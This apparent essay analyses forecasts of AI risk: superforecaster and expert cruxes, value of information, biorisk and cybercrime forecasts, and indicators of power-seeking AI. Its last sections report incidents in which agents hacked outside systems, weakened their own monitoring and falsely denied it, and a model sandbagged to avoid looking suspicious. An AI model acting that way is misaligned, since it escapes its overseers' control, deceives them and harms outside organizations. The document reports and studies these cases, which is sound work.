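| Maximum, H(U) | −0.001 × ln 0.001 − 0.999 × ln 0.999 | 0.0079 |
| Percentage of maximum | 100 × 0.0020 / 0.0079 | 25% |

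The event has a 1 in 200 chance of happening, yet learning whether it happens would remove about a quarter of this person's uncertainty on average, because half of the extinction risk they estimate (0.005 × 0.10, out of 0.001) comes from futures in which the event happens.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that no ordinary distance between old and new beliefs can be the value of information to someone with a decision to make. This rules out the average change in percentage points, which would be simpler to measure. Kullback–Leibler divergence, paired with entropy, meets the paper's conditions. It also treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% as a doubling of the risk, rather than as a change of only 0.1 percentage points.

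### Nine times as informative

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Source | Resolves by | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
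| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Experts believe that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |

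Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10). McCaslin and colleagues concede that questions written to be informative should beat questions users chose for other reasons. The average 2030 question from the interviews would still remove only about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

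With so few raters, one person can change the results. The superforecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the 3.55%, since the other seven averaged about 0.5% on that question. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold. The 6.34% also depends heavily on one strong opinion, and none of the differences between questions on the shortlist was statistically significant. The top question also gives little early warning, because it resolves in 2050 and requires a million deaths.

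The experts' ratings suggest that the people most worried about AI expect to learn little by 2030. Based on those ratings, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with only 0.63% for 2030 questions (p = .043). The experts' highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether by 2070 there would still be no AGI that tests and experts judged to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. If there were none, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters less worried. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI at all.

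The shortlist may also have left out better questions. The researchers included one question picked at random from those that had done badly in the first round. It was about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

### Looking for a crux together

A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued online and in about 35 moderated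 video calls, and they and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

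Participants in the 2022 tournament had complained that the written debate was slow and anonymous. This time both groups could summarize the other side's main arguments in terms close to that side's own, and they still disagreed. This is fairly good evidence that they weren't simply misunderstanding each other, though summarizing an argument may take less understanding than judging it well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To estimate how much the answer would narrow the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. In the median pair, the skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%.

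| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

A yes would widen the gap between them, and a no would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates in the last row into a 22% chance of a yes. Using that chance, a simple weighted average of the gaps is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. By their own measure, which is based on the same divergence as VOI, the reduction is 5.35% of the disagreement.

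The crux should narrow the gap, even by this small amount, only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if Yael's estimate of 31.5% is right, but it shrinks to about 20.9 if Blake's estimate of 15% is right.

### Why a large disagreement may not show up by 2030

The same holds for any two consistent forecasters. Each person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after learning whether the indicator occurred. If both give the indicator the same probability, and the more worried person will remain more worried whatever happens, the expected gap between their forecasts afterwards equals the gap today. They can expect that gap to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is.

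The Forecasting Research Institute makes a stronger claim in its summary of the project, suggesting that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This doesn't follow if they disagree about what will happen in the near future. In an example from the full report, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both believe extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't, but Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They would agree almost completely by 2030, when they would know whether the transformation had happened.

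The real participants were not like Alice and Bob. They often disagreed about what would happen by 2030, and they also disagreed about what it would mean. These are the two groups' median answers on six of the questions, with the concerned group's first:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
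| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.0% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |
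| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

Whatever happens in these six cases, the concerned group's median remains at least 25 times the skeptics'. The smallest ratio across all the questions was about 13, when participants imagined two separate events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. The skeptics would then put the risk at 1.3% and the concerned group at 17%.

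Part of the reason is that skeptics expect such a slow transition that rapid AI progress by 2030 need not alarm them much. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

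People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

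Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That may be sensible, since respected colleagues would probably have good reasons for doing so. But the question doesn't identify those reasons, so nobody else can watch for them. The answer would also do little to change the other group's view. The median skeptic would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, so Rosenberg and colleagues expected that question to widen the gap between the groups.

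The skeptics would raise their estimate roughly tenfold if AI systems killed people in two escalating disasters, but they thought this so improbable that the question's value of information was close to zero. A government might still make preparing for such disasters a high priority, because officials would have to react quickly if they happened.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country, in each case because of AI or people using it. The median answers were:

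| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years and the skeptics gave 30%. These totals are approximate because medians don't have to add up. For example, the skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to about 40% rather than 30%.

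The longer period explains only some of the convergence. Before 2100, the concerned group's median was 167 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe (20% against 0.12%), but less than five times theirs for the wider set of outcomes (35% against 7.6%). Much of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore about whether things will get as bad as extinction this century. This matters for policy because a law that prevents a disaster killing half of humanity is worth having even if the disaster would not have led to extinction. Several skeptics objected to being thought complacent, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

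Still, the two groups had somewhat different worries. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example by creating a global surveillance state, and the concerned group gave 2%.

### The untested link

All these scores depend on P(U|c), the probability of catastrophe that forecasters say they would give if the indicator happened. This number is both a prediction of how forecasters would react and a claim about how likely catastrophe would then be. Forecasters may not react as they predicted, and the claim may be wrong even if they do.

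The stated reactions already seem unstable. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%, up from 25% at the start. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%. Either answer makes sense, since deadly accidents would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. Individual answers varied widely, so the medians may exaggerate the reversal. But an event can't serve as a warning if more thought changes whether forecasters see it as raising or lowering the risk.

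People also change their minds for reasons they hadn't listed. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the superforecasters who rated the conditional trees roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or thinking through the scenarios, may have caused the increases. On average, the superforecasters had expected slightly less than a doubling, even if experts came to believe that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible.

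In the adversarial collaboration, one concerned participant cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes to AI had shifted within a few months. But the median member of the same group expected that a US law requiring tests of AI systems would not change their forecast. They thought such a law 80% likely, so they may already have taken it into account. Even so, the contrast suggests that people asked about one law at a time may miss the broader political change that would reassure them.

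Some participants had not thought about how they would react to future events. One skeptic, who put the risk at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realized that this meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. Other participants gave mathematically impossible combinations of answers. After asking for corrections, Rosenberg and colleagues dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts (2%) as impossible or clearly mistaken, but the consistent forecasts that remained could still be inaccurate.

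A conditional forecast is also easy to misread as advice. Participants mostly treated an indicator as evidence about what kind of world they would be living in. A forecaster might expect more danger if Congress has passed strict AI laws, because something alarming probably persuaded it to act. The same forecaster might still believe that the laws would reduce the danger. A legislator who read the forecast as a prediction of the laws' effects could vote against a measure the forecaster supports.

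Most of the questions resolve in 2030, though one of the 75, about AI systems writing academic reviews and commercial apps on their own, resolves as early as 2026. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again in 2030 to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. This would test whether participants correctly predicted their own updates, but not whether those updates were justified, because everyone could update as promised and still be wrong about what the indicator meant. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust the forecasts for 2100 from whichever side turns out to be right about 2030.

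Researchers can test the general skill of conditional forecasting on subjects with quicker answers. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which give results within hours and provide thousands of cases to compare. But there will be only one case for testing the claim that extinction becomes ten times as likely once AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

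## Worries that survive: misuse, cyberattacks and large accidents

Some worries hardly need indicators, because institutions already count the thing people fear. People who worry that terrorists will use AI to make a virus fear the deaths it would cause, and health authorities count deaths. Police forces record thefts, and utilities track how many homes lost power and for how long. A question about any of these can capture nearly all of the original worry.

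A definition loses this advantage when it mixes harms that people can count with harms they can't. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something intangible such as the collapse of democratic norms. Insurers could add up the damage, but historians might argue for decades about whether democratic norms had collapsed.

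### What LEAP's forecasters expect

In the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about several countable harms. For many questions, respondents gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people.

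One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance of it by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. For the median expert, that means roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031, so the question may well be resolved within a decade. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

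The experts and superforecasters nearly agree here, but their medians for extinction by AI differed about eightfold in the 2022 tournament. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and AI had improved enormously in between. Still, it fits the adversarial collaboration's finding that skeptics and worried people disagree much less about serious harm than about extinction.

The median expert's forecasts for two other questions were:

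| Question | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left governments and others less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of the world's population, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share of the risk was about 30%. The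 chance of a catastrophe from other causes was roughly 5% in both scenarios, so these experts apparently expect rapid progress to add a new danger without much reducing the old ones.

The cybercrime forecasts look less alarming beside the recent trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept growing at the same annual rate, they would pass $80 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. Losses of $80 billion in 2031 would therefore not be enough evidence on their own to blame AI.

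These two questions also measure different things. Even $70 billion of cybercrime in a year would not count as a harm event, because it would consist of many separate frauds and thefts and would total less than $100 billion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* similarly criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks because they typically focus on single events that do large-scale harm, while cybercrime does its harm through many small ones.

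### The virology exam and the laboratory

Forecasters have tried to estimate in advance how much AI might add to the risk from biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated the risk again for each of thirteen abilities that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might have by early 2026.

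The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people.

Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them as of April 2025. If the experts stood by their earlier answers, they should then have put the risk near 1.5%.

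A later survey partly tests this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. A model had passed the virology threshold months before the survey, but the median forecast was still 0.3%.

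This was a different panel, so the low number doesn't show that any individual forecaster went back on an earlier forecast. Safeguards might also explain the low number. The experts in the first study thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% if companies also made their models hard to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The simplest explanation is that many of the forecasters doubted that a model that did well on exams would help a beginner grow a virus.

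Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was testing that in a randomized trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction, and asked them to do three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the LLMs available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

| Share of novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
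|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five people in the first group and four in the second. These counts are enough to show that 27% was much too high, but not to rule out that LLMs doubled the success rate. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

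After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 5% of the others did. But they didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

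Forecasters underestimated AI on the exam and overestimated it in the laboratory. The laboratory result is closer to the original worry, because a terrorist has to make a virus and not just answer questions about one. An epidemic would be closer still, but waiting for one is a very slow way to find out which forecast is right. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, the result will favor the 0.3% forecast over the 1.5% forecast by only 99.7 to 98.5. It would take nearly 250 such years in a row to favor the lower forecast by twenty to one, although a single epidemic would favor the higher one by five to one.

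### How much of it was AI?

If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, hardly anyone will dispute the death toll for long, but people may well disagree about whether AI had anything to do with it. Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 show how hard AI's involvement is to establish, even for the agencies with the best information.

Software companies spent the summer fixing flaws at record rates, many of them found with AI's help. But Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on September 22 that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) described much the same situation on November 3. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims may take weeks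 to notice and report an attack, so a question that closed at the end of October could have resolved wrongly.

Attacks were also rising before this. National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC* reports that the agency dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. An increase in 2026 doesn't show what AI added unless we know how many attacks would have happened without it.

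Investigators can draw firmer conclusions when they can identify a tool. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, a framework that lets AI agents carry out attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also singled out Artex and named five similar frameworks, and that Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. Such frameworks are easy to detect because they try everything and make a lot of noise, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. Attackers also increasingly build new software for each target, which makes them harder to identify.

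People who agree that attackers used AI can still disagree about what difference it made. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. In Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, and after 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. A competent human could probably have done this with more time, so a strict "but for" test might exclude this attack and most others like it.

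But if attacks cost less, criminals can afford more of them. AI could double the number of attacks without enabling any that were previously impossible, and investigators who looked at each case separately might never find the effect. This is probably the best argument for looking at totals. Totals are also hard to interpret, though, because AI helps defenders too. GovAI thinks AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, and expects estimates of AI's contribution to remain uncertain even after the fact.

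Defenders can also do damage by accident. Johnson mentions outages that seem to have been caused partly by companies rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. If one of these outages closed a hospital, a "but for" test would probably count it as harm caused by AI, while a test that required an AI error would not. The worry about large accidents fits one of these tests better than the other, and the criteria should specify which one applies.

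Accidents are sometimes easier to attribute to AI than attacks are, because the company that runs the system knows it was running. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AI's involvement was clear, but the difficulty in such cases is getting the company to disclose what happened.

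Incident databases don't settle the matter either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" was. *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database, counts as an incident because a news article described AI carrying out attacks on a large scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) relies on language models to classify reports, and its pilot study compared eight models with two human experts on only ten incidents. A forecasting question resolved by these counts would partly measure how journalists write about cybercrime.

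### Criteria that avoid the problem

Some questions make matters worse by including a disputed attribution in their criteria. *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, a Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred, asked whether people would widely attribute such a theft to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 63 forecasters gave this a 5% probability. Wide attribution is fairly easy to check, but a company with an embarrassing security failure might prefer to blame AI, and the question could then resolve yes even if AI wasn't responsible.

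Officials can be just as vague. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. The warning has a deadline, but now that attackers commonly use AI, almost any attack on a water company might qualify, even one that did no harm.

The better criteria leave AI out of the event and put it somewhere easier to check:

| Criterion | What someone has to establish | What it leaves open |
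|---|---|---|
| Total cybercrime losses, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress | The FBI's published figure, and which scenario came true | What the losses would have been in the other scenario |
| A human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, with separate forecasts for different AI abilities | The deaths, the human cause and the test results | Whether those responsible used AI |
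| An attack in which the FBI or the NCSC names the AI tool | Whether either agency has named one | Whether the attack would have succeeded without it |
| A randomized trial in which novices with AI succeed twice as often | The results of the trial | Whether terrorists would do as well as volunteers |

LEAP's cybercrime question, for example, can be resolved without investigating any individual fraud. The median expert forecasts for 2031 are $70 billion in losses with rapid progress and $46 billion without it, and the $24 billion gap is an estimate of what rapid progress would add. Only one of these scenarios can happen, so nobody can check that gap directly. If losses reached $70 billion after rapid progress, the forecast would be right, but losses might have reached $70 billion without rapid progress too.

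The epidemic question has a similar advantage, though resolving it still requires some attribution. The survey that accompanied the laboratory trial counted accidental laboratory leaks as "human-caused", along with deliberate releases. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with such a leak, so a judge might wait years for an answer.

Only a randomized trial measures AI's effect directly, because it assigns access to AI at random. Researchers can run such trials with harmless laboratory tasks or attacks on practice networks, but not with real epidemics or blackouts. The most useful approach is probably to use a trial to estimate how much AI helps and a count of actual harm to see whether that help matters outside the laboratory.

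### From fifty deaths to millions

Suppose an AI system makes an error at a chemical plant and 60 people die. LEAP's harm question resolves yes, and some worried people will feel that events have proved them right. They should look at how likely the event was in the first place. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would almost certainly count as a harm event too, so the probability of the catastrophe, given that some harm event happens by 2050, is

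P(U|c) = P(U) / P(c)

A forecaster who gives the catastrophe 3% and the harm event 62% should therefore raise the 3% to 0.03 / 0.62, or 4.8%, if the event happens. The median expert gave an event by 2031 only about a 16% chance, so one that early could raise the risk as much as sixfold, but only if every route to the catastrophe began with an event by then. The risk might even fall if the event frightened governments into acting.

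The gap between 50 deaths and 800 million is also more than seven factors of ten. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an event half as likely, about one harm event in 150 would be that large. If each made it a third as likely, the figure would be about one in 2,700. It would take dozens of accidents of different sizes to tell which assumption is right, and even then the pattern might not hold for much larger events, because a virus, unlike an explosion at a chemical plant, can spread by itself.

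Forecasters don't treat large disasters as scaled-up small ones either. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts on biological risk expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. But the experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. An attack that killed 2,000 people would fit the experts' forecasts somewhat better, but it would do little to settle the disagreement about extinction.

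There is a similar gap for power cuts. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarizes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks on the US grid. A catastrophic attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far. The worst on record was therefore equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for a day. If AI agents cut off a million people for a day before 2030, that would be about 14 times worse than the worst on record, but a catastrophic attack would still be about 700 times larger. To cause one, the attackers would have to disable many more power companies at once and keep them down for days while engineers tried to restore power.

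## Worries that survive in part: AI that seeks power or hides its goals

An AI system that turns on its developers can leave clear evidence, such as logs of it resisting a shutdown, taking computers or money, or deceiving the people testing it. But many people worried about AI are most afraid of hidden misalignment, in which a system does none of this until it expects to win.

The visible behavior is still worth predicting. A model that makes clumsy attempts to grab resources shows that training can produce this behavior, and clumsy attempts would probably come before skillful ones. The case for worry would be weaker if no such attempts ever appeared. If developers see them and correct them, people can still disagree about whether the correction removed the bad goals or taught the models to hide them.

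### Two questions written in advance

One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed named as a warning sign "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The finished question resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it does at least one of these things autonomously:

- requisitions a large amount of computing power
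- opens or takes over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tries to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrates the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquires, seizes or interferes with weapons
- takes steps to spread itself, or to get around its developers' or users' attempts to curtail it
- hacks

The developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them to. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues used nearly the same question, with a threshold of $10 million and a deadline of 2030. The median concerned participant gave it a 30% chance and the median skeptic 5%. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.20% after a yes and 0.12% after a no, so they didn't expect to learn much from the answer.

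The other question is the collaboration's crux about METR. Its full wording requires METR, or a project with similar aims, to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild", meaning outside a controlled environment. The evaluators judge effectiveness by their own standards, in real conditions or a close simulation. A detailed, workable plan is enough for copying, but the model must succeed in resisting deactivation.

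### The record of 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier batch of cases, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In the best-known case, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), an agent hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to.

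In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

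The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

| Question | Clause | What happened by early December 2026 | Met? |
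|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | The system is the developer's own and cost at least $5 million | Leading models cost far more than that | Yes |
| Power-seeking | It hacks autonomously | The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches | Yes |
| Power-seeking | It gets around attempts to curtail it | Agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring | Probably |
| Power-seeking | Its developer then tries to disable or destroy it | No known attempt to retire a model because of these cases | Depends on what "system" means |
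| METR crux | Models can plan their own replication and acquire resources | Agents reached outside systems, but METR has not drawn this conclusion | Not yet |
| METR crux | Models can avoid deactivation in the wild | Some incidents went unnoticed for months, but no agent is known to have held out against a shutdown | No |

The power-seeking question resolves yes if any one of the listed behaviors occurs, so the answer depends on what it means to "disable" an "AI system". If stopping a single running agent counts, the question has almost certainly resolved yes, because developers do that all the time. If the whole model must be disabled, the answer is still no. The expert probably meant the whole model, since stopping one agent is too routine to cause much alarm.

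The finished question also omits the expert's word "cause". It requires that developers disable the system *after* the bad behavior, for any reason. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real system during a test. If Anthropic has since deleted that version to make room for a newer one, a judge who reads the question literally could resolve it yes. Adding "because of this behavior" would prevent that, but the judge would then have to find out why the developers disabled the system.

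A lab's own public report is enough to resolve McCaslin and colleagues' question about deceptive behavior, and the question has probably already resolved yes. Anthropic has reported that a Mythos model got hold of answers it was not supposed to see and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What each side said it would do

Neither power-seeking question has clearly resolved, so nobody has to make the update they promised yet. If METR reaches the conclusion described in the crux by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast will have given that outcome 25 times the probability that the skeptics' did. By their own account, the skeptics should then become about ten times as worried, while the concerned group's median should hardly move.

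Individual answers varied. One concerned participant would raise their forecast by ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Another would become less worried, since evaluators good enough to find these abilities by 2030 might also prevent the harm. A third couldn't tell which effect would be larger. A worried person who now says the 2026 incidents prove the fear right is therefore concluding more than most of this group said they would from much stronger evidence.

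A skeptic called James in the report explained in advance why a yes answer might not worry him. The abilities might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form, models might have them only in tests, and nobody need come to harm. People would also respond with better safeguards, and the AI might still be unable to improve itself. The incidents have weakened the argument that models might have these abilities only in tests, because the Medicare portal was real. The prediction about safeguards has held up fairly well so far, since OpenAI set up a framework for disclosing such cases and AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. A skeptic who reasons as James did can therefore remain calm without changing his standards, but one who agreed with the median skeptic should be preparing to change his view.

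Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the two sides may have pictured different events when they read the same words. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine one holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the criteria. What has happened so far is closer to the skeptic's picture, though a breach of a national health insurer is more than a technicality.

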